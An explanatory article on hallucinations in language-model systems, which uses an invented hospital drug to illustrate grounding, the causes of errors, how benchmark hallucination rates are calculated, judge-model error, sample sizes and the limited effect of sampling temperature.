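# Reducing hallucinations in language-model systems: temperature, self-checking, grounding and detection, and what each achieves

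## What a hallucination is and where a system can stop it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do many tools for doctors, lawyers and programmers. The models write fluently whether or not they are correct. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as true although neither its sources nor the facts support it, such as a wrong dose or a misreported ruling. A hallucination is called a fabrication if it names something that does not exist, such as an invented case, paper or entry in a patient's record.

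Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" covers. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of causes and remedies, defines it as content that is "factually incorrect, logically contradictory, or fabricated without a reliable grounding basis". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) argues for a narrower definition, a wrong answer given with confidence, which would exclude a hedged wrong answer such as "I am not sure, but maybe 40 mg". Its audit of 91 papers on hallucination found that only 35% defined the word that way.

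*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how people can disagree about what counts as a hallucination. A passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general questions might call it true. So a claim that a product "cuts hallucinations by 40%" means little unless we know what the vendor counted as a hallucination.

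### How a model writes

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that answers staff questions about the dosing of tarvedine, a made-up heart drug, from the hospital's own guidelines. Adults take 40 mg twice a day, adults with poor kidney function take 20 mg twice a day, and nobody takes more than 120 mg in a day. Staff ask 1,000 questions a month. The guidelines contain the answers to 950 of them and nothing about the other 50. Before any checking, 100 of the 1,000 draft answers contain a false statement.

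The model builds each answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. This is written $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$, where $t_i$ is the next token and $t_{<i}$ is everything before it. After "The usual adult dose of tarvedine is", the model might give "40" a probability of 0.6 and "20" a probability of 0.25, with the rest spread over other numbers. The software either picks the most probable token every time or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text, and the model computes probabilities for the next one. Temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one.

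No step in this loop checks whether the sentence is true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) points out that the usual training objective rewards the model for predicting the likely next token and has no explicit penalty for a false one. A wrong token also makes further errors more likely, because every later token depends on it. If the model outputs "20", the most likely continuation is one that fits 20 mg, perhaps with an invented reason for the low dose. Lamba and colleagues give the example of a biography in which the model writes "doctor" for a historical figure who was a lawyer, then invents a life story to fit the mistake.

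A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state without being given a document. The name comes from the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. They stay fixed once training ends, so they don't reflect a dose that changed afterwards. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of legal research tools, calls answering without documents the "closed-book" setting. In the "open-book" setting, the model receives relevant documents along with the question.

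### Groundedness and factuality

A statement is grounded if the documents that the model received or cites support it, whether or not those documents are right. It is factual if it is true of the world. Suppose tarvedine's manufacturer has just lowered the daily maximum from 120 mg to 100 mg, and the hospital has not yet updated its guidelines. Suppose also that the drug does work better with food, a point the guidelines leave out. Four answers from the assistant then come out differently:

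- "Adults take 40 mg twice a day" is grounded and true.
- "The maximum is 120 mg a day" is grounded but false.
- "Patients should take tarvedine with food" is ungrounded but true.
- "Adults with poor kidney function take the full dose" is ungrounded and false.

Only the last is a hallucination in the full sense, but the two mixed cases cause trouble of their own. The outdated maximum will pass any test that compares the answer with the guidelines, so somebody has to keep the guidelines right. The advice about food becomes worse if the model attaches a citation to it. Magesh and colleagues give the parallel case of an answer which correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a ruling about police questioning. They call such an answer misgrounded and count it as a hallucination. That seems reasonable, since "this source supports this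 statement" is itself a claim, and here a false one. (Their "grounded" is stricter than the usual computer-science sense: the source must also be law that applies to the question.)

A model can be good at staying within a given document and poor at recalling facts from memory, or the reverse. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) scored 15 models on several kinds of factual task. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus got 62.1% on long answers that had to stay within a given document and 30.6% on factual questions from memory. OpenAI's o3 got 36.2% and 57.1% on the same tasks. A hospital that needed answers based on its own documents would have picked the worse of these two models if it had compared their memory scores.

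### Where hallucinations come from

The cause of an error matters because a remedy that works on one cause can have little effect on another. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) showed this on three small models in *HACK*. They sorted wrong answers by whether the model had the relevant knowledge, meaning that it could reliably answer a plain version of the question. They then adjusted the model's internal activations to favour correct answers. This cut errors by as much as 22% where the model had the knowledge, and by less than 8% where it did not.

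Lack of knowledge is the obvious cause of hallucination. The tarvedine guidelines are an internal document, so presumably no model has trained on them. Rare facts on the open web are riskier. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented artworks and papers, and on real but obscure ones. The models tended to decline to answer about the invented items and to answer wrongly about the obscure ones, perhaps because training and tests reward guessing, and a guess about a real item has some chance of being right.

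When a model gets a well-documented fact wrong, it has often learned the fact but failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to where the fact appeared and had it supply the missing piece. To test recall, they asked four differently worded questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. Storage rates are unlikely to be as high for a hospital's specialist literature, because developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training.

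Kim and colleagues studied the same split by starting from the wrong answers of two smaller models. They reworded each question that a model got wrong, and varied the instructions and the decoding settings. In 62% of cases, at least one variant produced the right answer. In 36%, no variant produced the right answer or any expression of doubt. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about a fifth of the errors in this second group, and other methods corrected almost none. Simple fixes such as rewording are hard to use even on the recoverable questions, because typically only about one rewording in six to eight produced the right answer, and a builder who doesn't already have the answer can't easily tell which rewording to trust.

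A model can also firmly learn a false version of a fact. Alansari and Luqman cite the popular belief that Thomas Edison alone invented the light bulb, which models pick up because so much text repeats it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, looked for wrong answers in which a model had more confidence than it had, on average, in its correct ones. For one 7-billion-parameter model, these made up between 21% and 78% of the wrong answers to trivia questions, depending on how confidence was measured. More important for system design, models asked to reconsider such answers mostly reaffirmed them. Retrieved documents helped only partly. If half the web still gave an old tarvedine dose of 60 mg, a self-check would be a weak defence against that error.

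A model can have the right source and still report it incorrectly. Fan and colleagues required models to cite a source for every factual claim, then checked the claims against the sources' full texts. On research questions, with web search on, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a faulty reference for 7.0% of claims, but the cited source failed to support the claim in 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. Many of the papers were PDFs that the models could not open from the links, so some of the unsupported details probably came from memory, with a real citation attached, rather than from misreading the source.

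Plain misreading may be close to solved. In the simple grid worlds of *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what was directly visible and 25.3% of those about cause and effect. The hospital should probably worry less about the model misreading "20 mg" than about it failing to connect the kidney rule with a test result from earlier in the conversation.

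Sometimes the right document never reaches the model. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, as one of Wilgarten's. They think the search step probably matched the words "judge" and "Luther". A search of hospital guidelines can similarly return the children's dosing page for a question about an adult.

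The last cause is the conversation itself. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models problems piece by piece over several messages and had GPT-4o trace each failure to its origin. It traced 70–90% of them to the model's own earlier replies. That share is probably higher than in ordinary use, because they kept only problems that the model usually solved when it got everything in one message. On the narrower question of wrong references, Fan and colleagues found that 3–20% of those in a first answer came back in later ones. A simple partial remedy is to remove the model's past replies from the text it receives. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes cases in which a detail invented in an early reply had spread through the conversation, and the model recovered once the researchers did this.

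### The path of an answer

A nurse asks the assistant for the tarvedine dose for an adult with failing kidneys. The answer passes through six stages, and each remedy acts at one of them.

1. **Question.** The nurse's words go to the system, usually with the conversation so far. Dropping the model's old replies, or starting afresh, stops early errors from returning.
2. **Retrieval.** Software searches the guidelines for relevant passages. This is the first half of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds documents and the model answers from them. It supplies facts that the model never learned, provided that the search finds the right page.
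3. **Generation.** The model writes a draft from the question and the passages. Temperature acts here, on the choice of each token, and a low setting does nothing about a wrong token that is also the most probable one. The model can also abstain, that is, decline to answer, which is what the hospital wants for the 50 questions outside its guidelines.
4. **Self-check.** The same model examines its own work. In a verification chain it writes questions about its draft, answers them separately and revises. Alternatively, the system draws several answers and compares them. Both can catch unstable errors; a falsehood that the model learned firmly is likely to survive.
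5. **Outside check.** A separate program splits the draft into claims, meaning single checkable statements, and compares each with the source text. This is a grounding check, and companies sell it as part of hosted detection services. It is aimed at misread sources and unsupported additions, and it has no way to notice that the guideline itself is out of date.
6. **Human reader.** The nurse, or a pharmacist, reads the answer and may open the cited page. A reader with the right training can catch an error from any cause, but only by taking the time to read the source and judge whether it applies.

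Because the search comes first, the grounding check can miss its errors. If the search returns the children's page, the draft may follow that page faithfully. The grounding check then compares the draft with the same page and finds a match, so the nurse receives a wrong dose with a working link to a genuine hospital document.

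## Measuring how often a system makes things up

The value of a remedy depends on how many wrong answers the system gives without it. A remedy that halves them spares staff 50 wrong answers a month if 100 of the hospital's 1,000 monthly answers are wrong, but only 5 if 10 are wrong, for much the same price and delay. So the hospital needs to measure its own starting rate before it buys anything. It can't take that rate from a vendor or a leaderboard, because published rates measure different things.

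### Three rates from the same answers

Of the assistant's 1,000 drafts, 100 contain a false statement. Suppose that another 860 are right and that the model declines to answer the remaining 40 questions. Suppose also that each of the 960 actual answers makes five claims, and that a wrong answer has just one false claim among its five. The hallucination rate is then:

- 10% of all questions (100 of 1,000)
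- 2% of all claims (100 of 4,800)
- 71% of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly (100 of 140).

A vendor could report any of these figures as its "hallucination rate". The 10% is closest to what a nurse experiences. The 71% is narrower. It covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

The 2% looks reassuring mainly because it is a rate per claim, and each answer contains several claims. If every claim has the same independent chance $p$ of being false, an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one error with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. At $p = 2\%$, that is about 10% for five claims and 33% for twenty. Real errors tend to cluster, since one wrong token leads to others, so the true figure for long answers is probably lower.

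### How AA-Omniscience counts

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes one of the best-known hallucination rates. It comes from a benchmark (a standard test) of hard factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without documents or tools. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues report that they instruct each model to answer only if it is confident and tell it that declining is better than giving a wrong answer.

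A second model then grades each answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the number of answers in these four grades, the main measures are:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

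The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which excludes correct answers from the denominator. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. Under that definition, the article's figures for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, would add up to 142% of the questions. With the right denominator, the figures fit. Out of every 100 questions, the model did not get 46 right, and 88% of 46 is about 40 wrong answers. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the model's published net score of 13.

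The current version is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads it at the Max effort setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so the model gave 79 − 67 = 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. It did not answer 21 in 100 correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, at its Medium setting. Wrong answers make up 4% of the questions it didn't get right, so it gives at most 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives enough figures to compare the High setting fully with Fable, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

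| Model and setting | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 (calculated) | Declined or partly right per 100 (calculated) | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% (calculated) | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 58 | 4–5 | 37–38 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 65 (calculated) | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 48 (calculated) | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

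Opus has a lower hallucination rate than Fable but gives more wrong answers, 17 against 12. Fable answers more questions correctly, so it has fewer left to get wrong. A buyer who chose between them by hallucination rate would pick the model that gives users more wrong answers.

The choice between Fable and Carbon depends on what a wrong answer costs. The net score assumes that one wrong answer exactly cancels one right answer. If a wrong answer instead does $k$ times as much harm as a right one does good, Fable's value is $79 - 12k$ and Carbon's is about $58 - 4.5k$, and the two are equal at $k \approx 2.8$. A lawyer hunting for a half-remembered statute, who will look it up anyway, should probably use Fable. Someone who would act on the answer at once should prefer Carbon, and put up with getting no full answer to more than a third of the questions. Above a $k$ of about 4, Argon comes out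 ahead of both. (These thresholds are calculations from rounded figures, so they are rough.)

A model that can answer few questions correctly can also have a low hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Some very small models come close to this. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the current board, at 8%. On an earlier board from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined almost everything. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the better rates in the original test, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones.

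These figures give some idea of how readily each model declines to answer when it lacks an answer, though this may not carry over to questions asked with documents attached. They don't predict how the hospital's assistant will perform, because it answers from guidelines rather than from memory.

### Other reasons why published rates differ

The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of model. In Liu and colleagues' grid worlds, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 5.0% of questions overall, but on 25.3% of those about cause and effect and 0.1% of those that test whether a model recognises missing evidence. A test split equally between these two kinds of question would have given a rate of 12.7%. The choice of questions can also change how models rank. Kimi K2.6 was wrong less than half as often as GPT-5.4-mini overall (9.3% against 21.5%), but more than twice as often on cause and effect (47.4%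 against 22.2%).

Benchmark designers also choose questions for their difficulty. Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and cut the set from 6,000 to 3,000. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that net scores fell by 2 points on average, although the models had not changed. Hallucination rates on questions selected this way are likely to be far higher than on the routine questions that make up most of a hospital's traffic.

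Settings also matter. Carbon's figure was 4% at Medium effort and 11% at High. Instructions matter too, since a model told that a wrong answer is worse than none will probably decline to answer more often than the same model told only to "be helpful".

Some studies count "I don't know" as an error, along with confident falsehoods. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 lead authors of papers on hallucination, and 23 said that researchers should separate the two, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. The distinction matters for the hospital because a nurse opens the guideline after reading "I don't know" but may not after reading a confident wrong dose.

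### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A single grade works for a question like the one about coal coke but works badly for a page of advice, where 19 statements may be right and one dangerous. For longer texts like this, Sewon Min and colleagues proposed FActScore in 2023. It splits a text into short claims, checks each against a trusted source and reports the share that the source supports. Using Wikipedia as the source, they found support for only 58% of the claims in biographies written by ChatGPT.

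FActScore measures how many of an answer's claims are supported by one chosen source. If that source is Wikipedia, a true claim missing from it counts against the model, and a false claim that repeats one of its errors counts in the model's favour. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, uses web search instead. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each to make sense alone, for example by replacing "he was born there" with a sentence that names the person and the town. It then discards claims irrelevant to the question, searches for the others and decides whether the results support them.

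A model can score well on the share of supported claims by writing one safe sentence. Wei and colleagues therefore combined that share, the precision $P$, with a measure of how many supported claims the answer contains. They chose a number $K$ of supported claims that a reader would want and defined the recall of an answer with $S$ supported claims as $R_K = \min(S/K,\,1)$. The final score is $2PR_K/(P+R_K)$. With $K = 10$, an answer of two claims, both supported, scores 0.33, and an answer of twelve claims, ten of them supported, scores 0.91. This is a sensible way to grade an encyclopaedia article, but it could be a bad way to grade dosing advice, because the longer answer scores much higher despite its two unsupported claims.

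Some later tests weigh the seriousness of an error instead. In its version of a benchmark of legal work, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

### Questions about things that do not exist

Most factual tests compare replies with a reference answer, which may be wrong or out of date. Questions about invented things avoid this problem. If a tester makes up a drug and asks for its dose, any dose in the reply is a fabrication, and no specialist has to look anything up. Magesh and colleagues tested legal tools this way, using a fictional Judge Wilgarten.

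The tester has to search for the invented name first, because plausible names often belong to something real. The question should also resemble the ones people ask. A name with a standard drug ending, in a question that also mentions two real drugs, is a fairer test than "What is the dose of zzyqx?", where the name is easy to recognize as fake.

A model that passes a test on invented items may still be unreliable about obscure real ones, which gave the models in Fan and colleagues' test more trouble. A model could also pass by refusing everything unfamiliar. A good test set therefore pairs each invented item with a real but rare one, and counts a refusal as right for the invented item and wrong for the real one.

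A system that answers from documents can also be tested with questions about a real thing whose details are missing from those documents. If an assistant is told to use only the guidelines, and they don't say to take tarvedine with food, giving that advice would count as a failure.

### When a model does the grading

Experts are slow and expensive, so most large tests use a language model as the judge. Testers first compare its verdicts with those of people on the same answers. Jackson and colleagues tried four models as graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed best with manual grading. Wei and colleagues found that SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. They then looked closely at 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. So when a model and a person disagree, the person may be wrong, particularly if they are a hired rater with limited time.

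A single agreement figure can hide a useless judge. If 10% of the hospital's answers are wrong, a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time. Two separate figures are more informative: the judge's recall, which is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. With a true error rate $r$, recall $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the measured rate $m$ is

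$$m = rs + (1-r)f.$$

The less often a system makes things up, the more its measured rate reflects the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A true rate of 10% is then measured as 13.5%, which is tolerable, but a true rate of 1% is measured as 5.9%, and most of that is false alarms.

Comparisons suffer as well. If a remedy cuts the true rate from 10% to 5%, this judge reports a fall from 13.5% to 9.3%, so a remedy that halved the errors seems to have removed less than a third of them. Testers who know $s$ and $f$ can undo the distortion by turning the formula round:

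$$r = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

This works only if $s$ and $f$ are estimated from answers like the ones under test. It also assumes that they stay the same when the remedy changes the style of the answers, which is doubtful if, for example, the revised answers contain more citations and the judge is more likely to accept answers with citations.

Judges may also favour answers from their own model or its relatives. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judge models from different companies for some of its other benchmarks to reduce this bias. Changing the judge also breaks the comparison with older results. In its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis corrected the answer keys of two questions in a test on long documents and updated the judge. It warns that that test's new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

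Sometimes a judge isn't needed. In their tests on computer terminals, Liu and colleagues had models reply in a fixed format and used simple rules to compare the replies with the known answers. The hospital could do the same for doses by having the assistant fill in an amount, a unit and a frequency for each test question.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose the hospital tests 300 answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 right answers in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A true rate of 1% is therefore still just compatible with this result at the usual 95% confidence level. At 1,000 questions a month, that rate would produce about 10 wrong answers.

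If a system makes no errors in $n$ answers, the upper limit on its true error rate is about $3/n$. Thirty flawless answers, about as many as a sales demonstration might contain, are compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. The hospital would need 3,000 flawless answers to lower the limit to 0.1%. A single error in 300 answers raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

When errors do turn up, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

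$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}.$$

Thirty wrong answers in 300 give a rate of 10%, plus or minus 3.4 points. That is precise enough to show that the assistant has a problem, but often not that a remedy has helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%, a tester needs about 430 questions each before and after the change. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 each time. Running the same questions before and after reduces these numbers, because the tester can then look only at the answers that changed.

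These calculations treat the answers as independent. Three hundred questions about tarvedine amount to far fewer than 300 separate trials, since one misread page could make dozens of answers wrong. When Artificial Analysis raised the number of runs per question from 10 to 25 in its long-document test, the average margin shrank from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points. Extra runs average out the variation in a model's answers to the same question, but they can't make up for a question set that leaves out half of what staff ask about.

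### A local test

A hospital or law firm can measure its own rate in a few weeks, and most of the cost is experts' time.

1. **Sample real questions.** Draw about 300 at random from the logs, with their spelling mistakes and earlier messages left in. Questions that staff write specially for a test tend to be clearer than the ones they ask at work. If the system isn't running yet, questions to the pharmacy's telephone line are a fair substitute.

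2. **Add questions that have no answer.** A random 300 would include only about 15 that the guidelines don't cover, too few to measure anything. Add 100 more, some about invented drugs and some about real gaps in the guidelines, and keep their results apart. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 4% of the answerable questions and makes something up for 30% of the unanswerable ones. For the hospital's real mix of 95% and 5%, the overall rate is 5.3%. Pooling 300 answerable questions with 100 unanswerable ones would give 10.5%.

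3. **Run the whole system.** Use the same model version, instructions, search and settings that staff will use, and write them all down. A test of the model alone would miss errors from the search step.

4. **Have experts label the answers.** Two pharmacists should work separately, without knowing which version of the system produced an answer, and a third should settle disagreements. They mark each answer as right, partly right, wrong or declined, and note whether an error could hurt a patient. If they often disagree, the labels need clearer definitions before anyone counts anything. The same labels can later serve to validate a judge model, though 300 answers with a 4% error rate contain only about 12 wrong ones, so measuring its recall will need extra examples of errors.

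5. **Count needless refusals as well as wrong answers.** A needless refusal is one where the guidelines did contain the answer. Suppose a new setting removes 20 wrong answers a month and adds 200 needless refusals. The hallucination rate falls, but staff now have to look up 200 more answers themselves, and some may stop using the assistant and ask a public chatbot instead.

6. **Sort the errors.** Put each question that went wrong to the system again in about ten different wordings. Kim and colleagues found that ten gave nearly the same classification as thirty. If some wordings produce the right answer, the system can reach the fact and the fault lies in how it handles the question. If none does, the fix is more likely to be a better document or a better search.

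7. **Test again after every change.** A new model, a revised guideline or a new instruction can all shift the rate. Set aside some of the questions and don't look at them while adjusting the system, because a team that keeps tuning against the same 400 questions will end up with a system that does well on those 400.

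## Lowering the temperature

Many developers set the temperature to 0 as their first defence against hallucinations. The change takes one line of code and adds no cost or delay. It makes answers more repeatable, but most experiments suggest that it does little to make them more accurate.

### What the setting changes

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The software turns these scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax, which includes the temperature $T$:

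$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}$$

Here $l_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the tokens. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the logits, so the token with the highest logit gets more of the probability, while a temperature above 1 narrows them. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and always takes the token with the highest logit.

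Suppose the model has written "The usual adult dose of tarvedine is" and only three tokens could come next, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the formula gives the top token a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0) = 7.39/11.11$, or 0.67.

| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
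| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the top token is "40", the true dose, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of a wrong dose from 0.33 to 0.13, and lowering it to 0 cuts the chance to zero.

Suppose the model picked up an old dose from the web, so "60" has the logit of 2 and the correct "40" comes second. Lowering the temperature then reduces the chance of the right dose from 0.24 to 0.12 to 0. A nurse who asked ten times at temperature 1 would probably see the right dose two or three times, and might notice that the answers disagree. At temperature 0, the nurse would see 60 mg every time.

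Temperature does not change which token ranks first. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is $e^{(l_i-l_j)/T}$, which is above 1 at every temperature if $l_i$ is the larger logit. A low temperature therefore removes errors that come from sampling a lower-ranked token, but it makes the model repeat any error it ranks first. With the logits above, temperature 0 gives more correct answers than temperature 1 if the correct token ranks first in more than about 42% of questions and second in the rest.

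Even then, the gain may be small, because the top token often has a much larger lead than in this example. If one token leads its only rival by 4 points instead of 1, it already has a probability of 0.98 at temperature 1, so lowering the temperature can remove at most the other 2%.

The most probable token can also differ from the most probable answer. Suppose the correct dose is 40, and the model gives the next token a probability of 0.40 of being "20", 0.35 of being "40" and 0.25 of being "forty". The correct dose has a total probability of 0.60, but at temperature 0 the model always writes "20".

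In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) do not count temperature as a remedy for hallucination, for similar reasons. They work on maintenance procedures for heating and cooling equipment. Sampling at a low temperature can make a model's answers about these procedures vary less between runs, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

### Four temperatures, 35 models

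*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest test of the temperature setting and covers 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Roig filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents. Because the correct answers were known, a program could score the replies without a judge model. Some questions asked about people or details that weren't in the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication.

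Roig tested 35 models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each setting. All 35 were tested with about 32,000 tokens of documents, or very roughly 24,000 English words, 26 of them also with 128,000 tokens, and 11 with 200,000. Some models ran on more than one kind of hardware, which made 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of the 90 combinations (60%) and the least fabrication in 42 (47%). Roig takes the second figure to mean that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. The count doesn't support that, because it compares one setting with three higher ones combined. If all four were equally good, temperature 0 would have the least fabrication in about 25% of combinations by chance, and it did so nearly twice as often. The three higher settings had the least fabrication in the other 48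 combinations, an average of 16 each.

This doesn't show that temperature 0 reduces fabrication, either. At higher temperatures the eight runs differ, so good and bad luck partly cancel out when they are averaged. At temperature 0 the runs mostly repeat one another, so averaging removes less of the luck. Even if temperature 0 has no real effect, it should therefore come first more than 25% of the time, perhaps almost half the time, and it should also come last unusually often. The 60% for overall accuracy is a little above that range, so a small real benefit there is plausible.

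At 32,000 tokens, temperature affected overall accuracy much less than the choice of model did. The median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points, and Roig reports that it rarely exceeded 3. The gap between the best and worst models was over 70 points, with GLM 4.5 scoring 97.4% and Llama 3.2 1B scoring 24.8%.

Fabrication shows the same pattern. In Roig's results at 32,000 tokens, choosing the temperature with the least fabrication instead of the one with the best accuracy reduced fabrication by at most 3.5 percentage points. That reduction was for Llama 3.1 70B, which still fabricated in 49.5% of cases. Across models, the lowest achievable rate ranged from 1.2% to 78.3%.

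Temperature mattered more for questions that required the model to combine several documents, such as counting or adding up entries. On these questions, the gap between settings reached 10.6 points for Qwen 2.5 32B, and 11.9 for GLM 4.6 at 128,000 tokens. The best setting varied by model, so a builder with this kind of task has to test to find it.

For the hospital, a 2-point gain in accuracy would mean 20 more correct answers a month. That is worth having, and changing the temperature costs nothing, but a local test of 300 questions is too small to show which setting produces the gain.

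Roig tested no closed models, such as GPT or Claude, and all the documents were synthetic and in English. But other experiments also found small effects. Fan and colleagues, who included closed models, found that temperature made almost no difference to hallucination rates, and they cite a 2025 study by Mahmud Omar and others that found no significant reduction at temperature 0. *Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination* (Kabakuş, 2026) tested three small models and found that the wording of the instructions mattered more than the temperature. It scored answers by their similarity to reference answers, which is a rough measure of truth.

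*Grounded Optimization* (2026) compares the effects of temperature and a set of added defences in a system that uses GPT-4.1-nano to rewrite personal documents. Without the defences, the system averaged 2.48 detected problems per rewrite at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1. With them, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.24. Much of that fall is uninformative because the detector and the defence overlap for the most common problem, so its count automatically drops to zero. If that problem is excluded, the totals fall from 7 to 3 at temperature 0 and from 9 to 6 at temperature 1. The paper suggests that the model follows its instructions less reliably at higher temperatures, which may be right, but the evidence is a handful of errors.

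In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on multiple-choice exams, with ten attempts at each question. No model's accuracy changed significantly between temperatures of 0 and 1. Above 1, GPT-3.5 became incoherent, and its accuracy fell to zero at about 1.6.

On two of the ten subject exams, GPT-3.5 at temperature 0 tended to get a question right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt, while at higher temperatures its results on the same question were mixed. Its average score on each exam stayed about the same. Renze and Guven still recommended temperature 0 because it makes results easier to reproduce. Their exams reveal little about fabrication, because the model had to choose from four given answers and could not invent its own.

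### Long documents and endless repetition

In Roig's test, the amount of text a model received had a much larger effect than the temperature. The lowest fabrication rate of any model was 1.2% with 32,000 tokens of documents, 3.2% with 128,000 and 10.3% with 200,000. The last figure is not fully comparable with the others, because the 11 models that Roig tested at 200,000 tokens did not include the five with the lowest rates at 32,000.

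Following individual models is more informative. Qwen3 Next 80B and GLM 4.6 both fabricated in 7.0% of cases at the shortest length. Qwen3 Next 80B's rate rose to 8.0% at 128,000 tokens and 10.3% at 200,000, while GLM 4.6's rose to 13.8% and then 69.5%. A buyer could not have predicted this difference from their results at the shortest length. A few weak models fabricated less with longer documents, but most of these also became less accurate overall.

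These rates apply only to questions that the documents can't answer, and the hospital gets 50 of those a month. A model that fabricates 7% of the time would give staff three or four invented answers a month. At 25%, which was about the median rate at 32,000 tokens, it would give them twelve or thirteen. If the hospital now sends its whole set of guidelines with each question, it would probably gain more by sending only a few relevant pages than by changing the temperature.

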